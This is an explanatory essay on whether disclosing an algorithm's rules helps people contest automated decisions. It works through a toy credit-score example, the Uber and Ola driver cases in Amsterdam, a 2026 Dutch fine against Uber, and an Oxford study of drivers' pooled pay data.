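# Does disclosing an algorithm's rules let courts and affected people contest it?

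## What is disclosed, and what does contesting a decision require?

Companies and public agencies use algorithms to decide who gets a loan, how many hours of home care a disabled person receives, or whether a driver may keep working through an app. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a result, from a one-line points formula to a machine-learning model with millions of adjustable numbers that nobody wrote by hand. People who received unfavourable decisions have gone to court to find out how the algorithm works, and judges now quite often order the organisation to disclose it. Disclosure means handing over information about how an algorithm produces its results: code, a formula, data, documents, or the reasons for one result. To contest a decision means to challenge it, or the rule behind it, before someone who has the power to change it.

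An order to disclose how a decision was made can leave the decision unchanged. In the case behind the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as a bad risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit scorer to explain the logic of the assessment, and in October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken EU law by failing to do so. That ruling became final, but the company gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act because it thought the company had already done enough. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what a proper explanation must contain, but none of these proceedings dealt with whether she should get the phone contract.

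### What an organisation can hand over

An expert who reads a system's source code, the instructions that programmers write for the computer, can see what the system does, including where it departs from official policy. But code contains no facts about the claimant, and few claimants can read it. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), an early law article on automated government decisions, cites a systems analyst who thought that deciphering Colorado's benefits software would be slow and expensive even if the state had published the code. With a machine-learning model, the code matters less than the weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training, and nobody can use a list of a million weights without the means to run them.

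Anyone with a calculator can rerun a short formula if its weights are disclosed. But the formula doesn't show what the organisation believed about a person, so she also needs her input data, the facts that went into the calculation. She is usually the best judge of whether those facts are true and may be the only one with the papers to prove it, but she cannot work out from the data alone how much each fact counted.

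An individual explanation, such as "insufficient credit history", is an account of how one person's data led to one result. It is short and readable, and the organisation chooses what goes into it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows the basis for the decision, but she can't check the score or find out what result different facts would have produced.

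A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the result to change, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Computer scientists like these explanations because they are easy to generate and don't require examining the model's internals. But many of them can be true of the same decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes an applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired with one more year of experience and would also have hired if he were white. An employer free to choose between these explanations will presumably give him the one about experience, which helps him with his next application but gives him no grounds for contesting this refusal.

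Design and test documents record why the organisation built the system, what data it used, how often it errs and for whom. They are the best source on flaws that affect many people, though they rarely establish what happened in an individual case. Even partial records can be valuable. Citron requested Colorado's decision tables and the programmers' notes under freedom of information law, but received only the lists of corrections. Those lists showed that programmers had built more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007.

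Some researchers would also let the affected person enter altered facts into the model and see the new result, without seeing the model's insides. Organisations seldom offer this. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) call it what-if access in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, and argue that, on their reading, EU data protection law may already entitle people to it. Stewart proposes similar access with a cap of 50 queries. Huang and Grote also propose something similar, but warn that unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it.

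### Three ways for a decision to be wrong

Which of these materials a person needs depends on what went wrong. The organisation may have had wrong data, misapplied its own rule to correct data, or faithfully applied a rule that is itself unlawful or unfair.

Different errors can look identical from the outside. Citron describes a sixty-year-old food stamp recipient in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless despite the short stay with a relative, and that status can raise her allowance, but the software does not classify her as homeless. She has no way to tell why. Perhaps the caseworker entered the stay with her sister incorrectly. Perhaps a programmer mistranslated the policy, so that any stay with relatives rules a person out. Or perhaps the result depended on whether the caseworker had marked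 her as a "beggar", a criterion the software included with no basis in federal or state policy.

The line between a misapplied rule and an unlawful one depends on what counts as "the rule". Colorado's software denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. Judged against the statute, the software misapplied the rule. Citron argues that for the patients the code was the rule, and that programmers had in effect made new policy without anyone noticing. It seems most useful to treat the official rule as the standard, because an agency can fix bad code without changing its policy, whereas a claimant who objects to the policy has to persuade somebody to change it.

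### A credit score worked through

Take an invented lender with a very simple formula:

Score = 500 + 40 × (years of the oldest account, at most 5) − 120 × (missed payments)

The lender accepts applicants who score at least 600 points. An applicant has held her oldest account for three years and has never missed a payment, but the lender's file wrongly shows that she missed one.

| What the lender's file shows | Calculation | Score | Result |
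|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, 1 missed payment | 500 + 120 − 120 | 500 | Refusal |
| 3 years, none missed | 500 + 120 | 620 | Acceptance |
| 2 years, none missed | 500 + 80 | 580 | Refusal |
| New account, none missed | 500 + 0 | 500 | Refusal |
| 5 years or more, 1 missed payment | 500 + 200 − 120 | 580 | Refusal |

Suppose she obtains only the formula. She puts in the facts as she knows them, gets 620, and concludes that something is wrong, but she cannot tell what. A file that wrongly showed her account as two years old would also have led to a refusal. Even if the lender tells her that she scored 500, either a false missed payment or an account entered as brand new could explain the score. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision, and she has only enough for a review.

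A loan applicant who sees only her own data can spot a falsely recorded missed payment and demand a correction. But she can't show that the error affected the decision, because she doesn't know the lender's rules. The lender may ignore missed payments, or it may refuse everyone with a score below 700, including her. It could correct her file and let the refusal stand without telling her why.

With both, she can complete her argument. Her current file gives 500, so the lender did apply its formula. The corrected file gives 620. Freiesleben and colleagues state the general principle as a theorem, which assumes that the model decides correctly on true data. If someone then proves that the true data differ from the recorded data and that the difference changes the result, the decision is wrong by the decision maker's own standard. The assumption helps her, because the lender can reject it only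 by disowning its own formula. What-if access would be nearly as useful to her here as the formula, because she could enter three years and no missed payments and see the acceptance.

In a second version of the case, her file correctly shows three years with no missed payments, but the score is still 500 because a programmer wrote the software to give points only for accounts of five years or more. She can find the fault only by comparing the data, the formula and the score, and somebody has to read or test the code to learn its cause.

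Finally, suppose that she did miss a payment. Her data are accurate, the formula gives 500, and there is nothing to correct. The formula still shows that one missed payment leads to refusal in every case, because even the longest history only brings the score back to 580. It also shows that the lender refuses a person with a spotless record and a two-year-old account, which will hurt young people and recent immigrants. She may well think this unfair, but the formula alone can't establish that. She would need test documents and other people's results to learn whom the lender turns away and whether these features predict default. She would also need a law that forbids such a rule and a forum that can strike it down. If she missed the payment because she was in hospital, she could also make the more modest request for an exception, which somebody at the lender must have the discretion to grant.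 Her hospital stay would be what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, meaning facts that the formula doesn't take into account and that would have changed a sensible person's mind.

Real scores have far more inputs, which weakens some kinds of disclosure more than others. In this toy example, only a change to the missed payment would turn her refusal into an acceptance, so a counterfactual would lead her to the error. With fifty inputs, the counterfactual might concern any of them. Huang and Grote discuss a mortgage applicant in this position and conclude that the bank should simply show her the file and ask whether it is right.

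### The steps of a successful contest

An applicant who has both the formula and the data must still complete a sequence of steps to get a loan, and failure at any step can end the attempt.

1. Learn that an algorithm decided. Citron found that benefits systems in California and Texas had cut people off without any prior notice.
2. Obtain the information. The woman in Austria got stuck here with a final judgment in her hand.
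3. Understand it. This often takes an intermediary, meaning a union, lawyer, regulator, journalist or researcher who can turn a disclosure into a challenge.
4. Find a defect. There may not be one, since many refusals are correct under a lawful rule.
5. Tie the defect to a legal ground. Plenty of harsh rules break no law.
6. Reach a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an internal appeal with real authority.
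7. Obtain a remedy: the loan, benefit or job itself, or a change to the rule. Colorado took about two years to remove the limits that shut out cancer patients, although a newspaper had reported the problem in 2005.

A disclosure order acts directly on the second step. A good explanation also helps with the third, and the rest depends on other things.

Stewart tried to measure how much access to evidence matters, using 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Of the 120 that had ended, people with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it in 1 of 11. We can learn little from this gap about what disclosure orders achieve. Lawyers tend not to bring cases they cannot prove, and Stewart cautions that the figures don't show cause and effect. One person also did all the coding. The definition of access is a bigger problem. Stewart counted borderline cases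 as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, so strong cases almost automatically counted as having access. Stewart also counted plaintiffs who had only inferred a pattern from published or aggregate results, with no disclosure from the other side.

In the same collection, Stewart lists six suits against online platforms that failed despite what the coding labels full access. Stewart attributes the failures to Section 230, the US statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but the Supreme Court never reached Section 230 in one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It ruled on the complaint alone and held that the plaintiffs had not described aiding and abetting. Either way, the suits failed at the fifth step, where more disclosure would not have helped.

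### Legal routes to the information

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of their own data from a company or agency and, for automated decisions, to meaningful information about the logic involved. They can request both without suing. Automated decisions, under Article 22, are those with legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement. The Court of Justice treats the right to information about the logic as a means of contesting the decision, and does not accept a bare formula as an explanation.

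In the United States, constitutional due process requires the state to give notice and a fair hearing before it takes away a protected interest such as Medicaid. It doesn't bind private lenders. To decide how much procedure a claimant gets, courts use a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), weighing the person's interest, the accuracy that extra procedure would add, and its cost to the government. Citron thinks this test works badly for software. Paying an expert to analyze the code looks absurdly expensive when a court considers only one claimant, but once programmers fix the fault, everyone benefits at almost no further cost.

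Freedom of information laws let outsiders, including journalists and academics, request records from public bodies, but they are of little use for getting a private company's internal files. Those files can be reached through discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit can compel each other to produce evidence. However, the claimant has to get her case into a forum and allege a defect before she has seen the material that would reveal one. Stewart says the wait is months to years and that a lawyer is effectively required.

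A US lender must send a refused applicant a statement of its main reasons, called an adverse action notice, even if she doesn't request one. Stewart objects, correctly, that the recipient can't verify the calculation from it. The notice may still be enough to reveal a plain data error. If it mentioned a missed payment, the applicant in the example would be alerted to the error, though she would learn nothing about the 120 points.

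### The case for a right to contest

Citron starts from a distinction in American administrative law: the public can comment when an agency makes a general rule, and a person can have a hearing when the agency applies a rule to them. Software does both at once and escapes both checks, because nobody comments on code and hearing officers tend to trust computer output. She wants systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every small decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on the machine. She also wants vendors to publish source code, and agencies to run test cases with known answers before launch. A 2007 audit of the Texas system showed the need for testing when it found wrong food stamp determinations in four of six test cases. Much of this programme is quality control by the agency and requires no action from the claimant.

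Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in the United States, modelled on due process, in addition to the system-wide regulation that most American proposals favour. They classify possible designs by whether the law sets detailed rules for how a challenge proceeds or leaves an open standard, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or adds substantive rights. Article 22 of the GDPR looks like an open standard. It requires "suitable measures", including at least human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, but sets no deadline for the review and no test for when a challenge should succeed.

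Critics reply that such rights hold algorithms to a higher standard than human officials, and that most people lack the statistical knowledge to use the information they receive. Some would rather have independent institutions vouch for a system's safety, as regulators do for medicines. Huang and Grote take these objections seriously but answer that relying on such institutions leaves the individual with no say in her own case. The worked example suggests that each side is right about a different kind of defect. The applicant is better placed than any auditor to notice that she was wrongly recorded as missing a payment, but she would struggle to show that a rule wrongs thousands of people. For that kind of complaint, *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a later law article, proposes that groups should have their own right to contest.

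## What happened after courts ordered Uber and Ola to explain decisions about drivers?

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided three cases that a group of British drivers and one Portuguese driver had brought against Uber and Ola, two ride-hailing platforms. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of 'Ride Hailing apps' and their drivers* (2021), James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who had won a case against Uber in the UK Supreme Court a month earlier, led the litigation. Their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), and an allied data rights group, Worker Info Exchange, backed the drivers, who sued in Amsterdam because a Dutch company, Uber B.V., owns the Uber app.

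### The first rulings

In two of the cases, one against Uber and one against Ola, drivers asked for their personal data and for the logic behind any automated decisions. They hoped that evidence of close control by software would help prove they were employees. To get the logic, they had to show that the decisions met the Article 22 test of significant effect and no meaningful human involvement.

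The Uber case was largely about how the company assigns rides. Van Helden (2021), in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, summarizes Uber's description of the system. The software groups nearby drivers and passengers into a batch and finds the best pairs using location, direction of travel, traffic, expected pick-up times and the drivers' stated preferences. If a passenger has ever given a driver one star, the software won't pair them again. Uber accepted that the allocation was automatic but argued that it did not significantly affect drivers. The court agreed and did not require Uber to explain the logic.

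As with Uber, the court did not accept that Ola's ride allocation, its detection of irregularities or the "earning profiles" it kept on drivers affected them significantly. But Ola also automatically fined drivers for rides its system classed as invalid, and the court held that these fines did affect drivers significantly, because they reduced what drivers were entitled to under their contract. It ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could check whether the processing was correct and lawful. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that, as far as they knew, no court in Europe had previously recognised a right to such an explanation. They had expected the GDPR's provisions on explanation to continue to have no practical effect.

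Four drivers brought the remaining case after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Three worked in the UK and one in Lisbon, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber accused some drivers of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, and others of manipulating the app to pick out expensive rides before accepting them. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them and asked Uber to disclose its logic. Uber replied that the software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated. Two of the team's employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, it said.

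The drivers did not contest this description, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore found that people had made the decisions, and it refused the request for the logic behind them. But it ordered Uber to give two of the drivers the data behind their deactivations.

### An order to reinstate six drivers

The same court had already ruled the other way on 24 February, in favour of six other deactivated drivers, five British and one Dutch, who had brought a separate claim. That ruling did not become public until 14 April. It was a default judgment, given because Uber did not appear. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports that the court held that the deactivations were based solely on automated processing. The court gave Uber a week to reinstate the drivers, with a penalty of €5,000 for each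 day of delay, up to €50,000, and ordered it to pay them a total of just under €99,000 in compensation.

Uber said it had only just learned of the case. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, answered that bailiffs had delivered the summons and the judgment to Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. The trade news site TaxiPoint reported that Uber was applying to have the judgment set aside on the grounds that the claimants had not followed the correct procedure. No published report seems to give the result of that application or confirm that Uber reopened the six accounts or paid the compensation.

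Neither court had tested how Uber dismisses drivers, so the February and March rulings do not show a disagreement about it. Uber lost in February because it did not appear in court, and it won in March because the drivers did not challenge its account of human review.

One of the six, the London driver Abdifatah Abdalla, got his licence back through a separate case. Uber had accused him of sharing his account after its app detected sign-in attempts from two different places. A month after Uber deactivated his account, Transport for London, which licenses the city's private hire drivers, revoked his licence, so he couldn't work for Uber's competitors either. He appealed, and on 12 April 2021 the City of London Magistrates' Court ordered Transport for London to restore the licence. The court found that "no investigation has taken place" and criticised the regulator's willingness to accept Uber's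 evidence. Abdalla could win without knowing the logic of Uber's fraud detection because the regulator had to justify its own decision in court.

### Which decisions the appeal court counted as automated

The drivers appealed in all three of the March cases, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of their requests, even though it read the law narrowly. Article 15 gives a right to information about a decision's logic "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers. The Dutch text could be read to include partly automated decisions, but the court relied on the English and French versions, and on guidance from European regulators, to limit the right to fully automated ones.

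In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note on the three judgments, Metikoš (2023) argues that the English and French texts are just as open to a broad reading. The Austrian data protection authority had granted a request in 2020 even though the decision it concerned was not fully automated. Metikoš accepts that the provision is badly drafted and that the court's view is understandable, but worries about the many cases where a person formally makes a decision that an algorithm has largely determined.

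Under the court's reading, the drivers could learn the logic of a system only if it met both parts of the Article 22 definition. According to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*, they asked Uber about ride matching, the "upfront pricing" system that calculates fares, and how Uber works out average ratings. They asked Ola about a "fraud probability score", the earning profile and the allocation of journeys. Because the court confined the right to Article 22 decisions and still granted most of these requests, it must have rejected the lower court's view that such systems have little effect on drivers. The appeal court's position seems more realistic, because although a single match may be worth a few euros, a driver's income from the app comes entirely from matches and fares that software has chosen.

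The effect of deactivation was hard to dispute, because Uber had ended the drivers' contracts and cut off an important source of income. The dispute was over human involvement, and this time the drivers contested Uber's account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports Uber's claim that software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for many kinds of fraud, and that two members of the risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to look beyond the software's output for facts that confirmed fraud or ruled it out.

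The court thought Uber had described a review procedure without showing that it made any difference. Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions about three of the four drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team, which worked from Kraków according to WageIndicator, had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. It concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court, the London barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the drivers' side. It also found that Uber had profiled the drivers by using the software's data to assess their reliability and behaviour.

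This does not establish that Uber's reviewers always approved whatever the software flagged, since Uber may have had evidence of careful reviews and failed to produce it. But only Uber could know how often its staff overruled the software, and it seems fair that it should lose if it won't say, because a driver has no way to prove that a reviewer in another country spent only thirty seconds on a file.

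The remaining driver lost. Uber had told that driver what behaviour led to the deactivation, whereas its messages to the other three gave no specifics. Uber also said, and nobody disputed, that it had held a personal interview before closing the account. The court considered it plausible that a person had really been involved, so the driver had no right to the logic of the software, even if the software had prompted the suspicion.

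An interview may well help an accused driver more than a list of factors would, because the driver can answer the accusation before losing the work. But a platform could hold an interview and still do what the software recommended. The legal test gives companies a reason to add human review, as lawmakers presumably wanted, but adding that review can also remove the duty to explain the algorithm.

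### The trade secret defence

Uber argued that information about its fraud controls was a trade secret, valuable because Uber kept it confidential. It said fraudsters could use the information to evade the controls, and competitors could copy them. Ola raised a similar defence. These are reasonable concerns, at least about detailed rules and thresholds. If Uber published the exact number of cancelled trips that triggers an alarm, a dishonest driver could stop one short.

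The court rejected the defence on two grounds. First, the exception Uber relied on limits the right to a copy of one's data, and the court held that it does not limit the right to information about automated decisions. Second, Dutch law lets an organisation refuse access where necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others, but Uber and Ola had refused to provide any information, and the court thought they could protect their secrets by withholding only part of it.

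The drivers did not win access to the code or the formula. In the deactivation case, Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and their "weighting" at an aggregate level. In the Ola case, the court said the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Metikoš sees this as a departure from an influential academic argument that Article 15 requires only a general description of a system, prepared before the system is used to make decisions.

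An explanation of this kind gives more detail than the bare reason in the lender example but less than the full formula. A driver might learn that Uber relied mainly on a pattern of short cancelled trips and less on sign-ins from unusual places. A driver who had made those trips for an innocent reason, or had never made them, could then begin to argue against the decision. But the driver could not prove from this explanation alone that the corrected facts would have changed the result, because an aggregate weighting does not show where the threshold lies.

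### What Uber supplied, and what the court made of it

Six months later, on 5 October 2023, the District Court ruled that Uber had not complied with the order for two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalty payments, which a court imposes for each day a party fails to comply. At €4,000 a day, that covered 146 days, and the total would keep growing until Uber complied.

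The main public account of what Uber handed over comes from ADCU, which was on the winning side. According to its *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber only supplied more information about the human review, which the appeal court had dismissed as symbolic. By ADCU's account, drivers learned nothing about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the automated part. Uber again cited trade secrets and security, and again argued that the decisions had not been automated.

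Uber may have believed that its employees made the decisions, which would explain why it described what they did. But a higher court had already settled that question, and the District Court would not reopen it. Judge R.A. Dudok van Heel wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model. She refused to suspend or cap the penalties because an uncapped sum could give Uber enough incentive to comply.

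Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the court found Uber's explanation sufficient for a third driver, presumably the last of the three who had won a right to an explanation on appeal. The finding suggests that Uber could satisfy the order without revealing its fraud controls. There is no sign of what the driver did with the explanation, or whether it led anyone at Uber to reconsider.

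Uber owed the €584,000 in penalties to the drivers, which comes to €292,000 each if split equally between the two. The default judgment of 2021 had awarded the six drivers an average of about €16,500 each for the deactivations themselves. A driver was therefore owed far more for Uber's refusal to explain a dismissal than for the dismissal itself, although the penalties were for disobeying a court and did not compensate for lost earnings.

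There seems to be no published record of whether Uber appealed, paid, or eventually gave the two drivers the missing information. The case's entry in the database of Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), has no update after October 2023. There is also no report that Uber restored the drivers' accounts. Descriptions of the appeal judgment mention an order to provide information but no order to reinstate anyone.

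### The French complaint and the fine of 2026

While the Amsterdam cases were under way, a much larger group of drivers was pursuing a complaint through regulators. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The complaint covered what Uber told drivers, where it sent their data, and its automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform. According to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, the CNIL passed the complaint to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, and the Dutch authority opened an investigation in April 2021.

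The complaint produced three fines. The first, in December 2023, was €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). Uber had not been clear about how long it kept drivers' data or which countries outside Europe it sent the data to, according to The Brussels Times' *Uber fined €10 million for lack of transparency in the Netherlands*. In July 2024 the Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million for transferring drivers' data to the United States. The decision on automated deactivation came last, in August 2026, and carried a fine of €824,990,000, the second-largest yet under the GDPR.

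The Dutch privacy authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had blocked drivers with no human involvement in two situations. When the software flagged possible fraud, such as needless detours to inflate a fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them, it suspended the account temporarily. When a driver's customer ratings fell too low, it suspended the account and, if the ratings stayed low, closed it permanently. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The authority's spokesman told Newman (2026), in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*, that the lack of reasons had kept drivers from properly understanding and challenging the decisions.

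On fraud, the authority's finding covers only temporary suspensions, whereas the drivers in the Amsterdam judgments had been dismissed permanently, after a review that the appeal court considered symbolic. The authority's decision therefore does not confirm or contradict what the court said about the risk team in Kraków. The authority also had an easier case to make, since it found no human review at all.

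Uber rejected the decision and called the fine disproportionate. Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review. It denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reported Uber as saying that it "no longer" closed accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which implies that it once did. The difference may come from a journalist's paraphrase, but it matters because permanent closure by software was the authority's most serious finding.

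Uber also pointed to the small number of people affected, saying that in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. Even a short suspension can be costly for someone who lives on each week's fares, though how costly depends on its length, which Uber's description of the suspensions as "brief" does not specify.

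Uber has appealed, and no court has issued a final ruling yet. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from October 2026, Uber has stopped the violations. Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension.

The fine goes to the state, so the drivers receive none of it. The CNIL told the complainants the outcome, but anyone who wants compensation has to claim it separately. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that had helped the French drivers seek their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action to claim compensation. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* describes another collective claim against Uber, which seeks damages over automated pay and ride allocation, not over deactivations.

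### What the lawsuits and the investigation achieved

The lawsuits were faster. The deactivated drivers filed their claim in October 2020 and had an enforceable right to an explanation by April 2023, while the French drivers waited six years for a decision on automated deactivation. The suits also settled two points that other workers can use in Dutch courts: a company must back up its claim that people review the software's decisions, and it cannot refuse to give reasons by making a general claim of trade secrecy. But very few people benefited individually, and even they had trouble getting what they had won. Of the four drivers who contested their deactivations in that case, one lost, one received an explanation that satisfied the court, and two were still waiting in October 2023.

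The Dutch authority could impose a much larger penalty. At €4,000 a day, the payments to the two drivers would take about 565 years to equal the fine. A company that sees its fraud controls as a valuable secret might accept the daily penalty, but it would find a sanction based on its annual turnover much harder to ignore. The authority could also gather evidence itself, whereas the drivers had to rely largely on what Uber chose to tell the court. And it looked at Uber's practice over five years, so a change in that practice helps drivers who never complained.

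It is less clear how much of the change was due to the authority. According to its decision, the conduct it punished ended in or before 2022, and the fine came four years later. By 2022 Uber was facing the investigation, the drivers' appeal and a good deal of bad publicity, any of which could have led it to put people back into the process.

The Court of Appeal ruled on how Uber had made its decisions and what it had to explain, and the authority ruled on whether a person had been involved. Neither decided whether the fraud accusations were true, which probably mattered most to the accused drivers. The drivers had wanted the explanations so that they could challenge their dismissals, but there is no record that any of them did. Drivers in the planned class action may not need the explanations. If the authority's decision survives the appeal, they could argue that their deactivations were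 unlawful because no human took part, whatever the software based them on.

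## What can workers do together with pay and dispatch data?

Uber's software sets the pay for every trip and chooses which driver to offer it to, but each driver sees only their own results. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, quote a UK driver who earned £32 from a trip for which the passenger had paid £64. Uber responds to such complaints that a cut that large is "not the case when averaged out over the week". Both may be right, and the driver could work out their own average from their complete file, but they couldn't use it to explain a fall in pay. The cause might be a new algorithm, a quiet winter, different working hours or more drivers on the road, and the driver would not know whether other drivers had gained or lost.

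Drivers can detect changes in pay or dispatch more reliably by pooling their files. Over hundreds of drivers, lucky and unlucky trips tend to cancel out, and one person's habits can't explain a change that affects most of them at once. Drivers can see such a change without the code, but the pooled records don't show which inputs caused it.

### The Oxford study of Uber pay

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, the data rights group that backed the Amsterdam lawsuits. Drivers signed an affidavit that let the group request their data from Uber under the right of access. The study uses Uber's responses from October 2023 to December 2024, which cover 258 UK drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers removed names and other identifying details, and held a workshop with 15 drivers to help decide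 what to measure.

The drivers most wanted to know about dynamic pricing. Uber used to calculate UK fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and across the UK by that summer. Under this system, the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Uber has not disclosed all the factors involved. It also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports, and it bans drivers from asking passengers what they paid. The drivers could still recover the fares through access requests under data protection law, because the files Uber sent in response included them.

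| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation, but fuel, insurance and other costs have not been deducted. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court agreed with an employment tribunal that waiting for a ride counts as work, but Uber still pays only from when a driver sets off to collect a passenger.

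Hourly pay fell by 14% with waiting time included and by 3% without it, so most of the loss came from longer waits. The drivers may not be able to blame all of that loss on the pricing algorithm, because waiting time also depends on how many drivers Uber signs up, and drivers at the workshop complained of thousands of new arrivals.

Uber's average share of the fare did not change, which supports the company's claim that its cut has stayed stable. But Uber now takes a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose a driver makes two trips, with fares of £10 and £40. At a fixed 25%, Uber keeps £12.50. If it takes 10% of the cheap fare and 40% of the expensive one, its average share per trip is still 25%, but it keeps £17. Binns and colleagues found that what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. Some of that rise may be inflation,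 since they don't mention adjusting the figures for it.

The researchers also followed 114 drivers who had worked through both years. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, and 93 of them were worse off. The researchers describe this £1.45 drop as larger than the one for all drivers, although that was £3.14. Their description would make sense if they had not adjusted the 114 drivers' pay for inflation.

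The weakest result is about how predictable pay is. The researchers trained models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in later years from more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Trips from 2021 predicted 2022 pay with a score of 0.84, but trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay with a score of −54. Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned about pay over the years may no longer help them. But in the same study, trips from 2017 predicted 2023 pay with a score of 0.79, and trips from 2019 predicted 2024 pay with a score of 0.83. Those models should also have failed if dynamic pricing had made old experience useless, so the −54 looks more like a fault in one unstable model.

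Binns and colleagues acknowledge that 258 volunteers are a small sample of about 100,000 UK drivers, and that drivers who already had problems with Uber may have been more likely to sign up. They also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. They measured inflation with the Retail Prices Index, which usually runs higher than the main official measure, so the 3% fall might disappear with a different index. The findings on Uber's share are firmer, because under a fixed commission its share could not have ranged from below zero to more than half the fare.

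Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures in this report" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It also said that its UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, TaxiPoint reported, but that total doesn't show how much drivers earn per hour. The BBC said that Worker Info Exchange commissioned the study, and the group had an interest in the result. But the researchers published their code and data, so Uber could identify any figure it thinks is wrong.

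### Getting usable data out of an access request

Drivers had trouble getting their data. In 2020 their union wrote on a crowdfunding page that Uber "always blocks the process and refuses to accept any collective approach" (Fortune, 2020). Uber said in a statement that when it can't provide certain data, it explains why, for instance because the data don't exist or sharing them would infringe another person's rights (Dutch News, 2020). Binns and colleagues say that getting platforms to respond often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers, which few drivers could manage alone.

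A typical response contained 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them tables from different parts of Uber's systems. No trip number linked payments to journeys, so the researchers had to match them by timestamp. They built software to make the tables readable for Worker Info Exchange's staff.

The worst gap was in the fares. In February 2022 the "original fare" column stopped showing what the passenger had paid, and the commission charges disappeared from the payment table. This coincided with changes Uber made to its payment system after the Supreme Court ruling, so it may not have been an attempt to hide anything. A year later the column showed what passengers paid again, which the researchers confirmed with drivers and passengers. Because of the gap, they have no data on Uber's share of fares for the year immediately before dynamic pricing.

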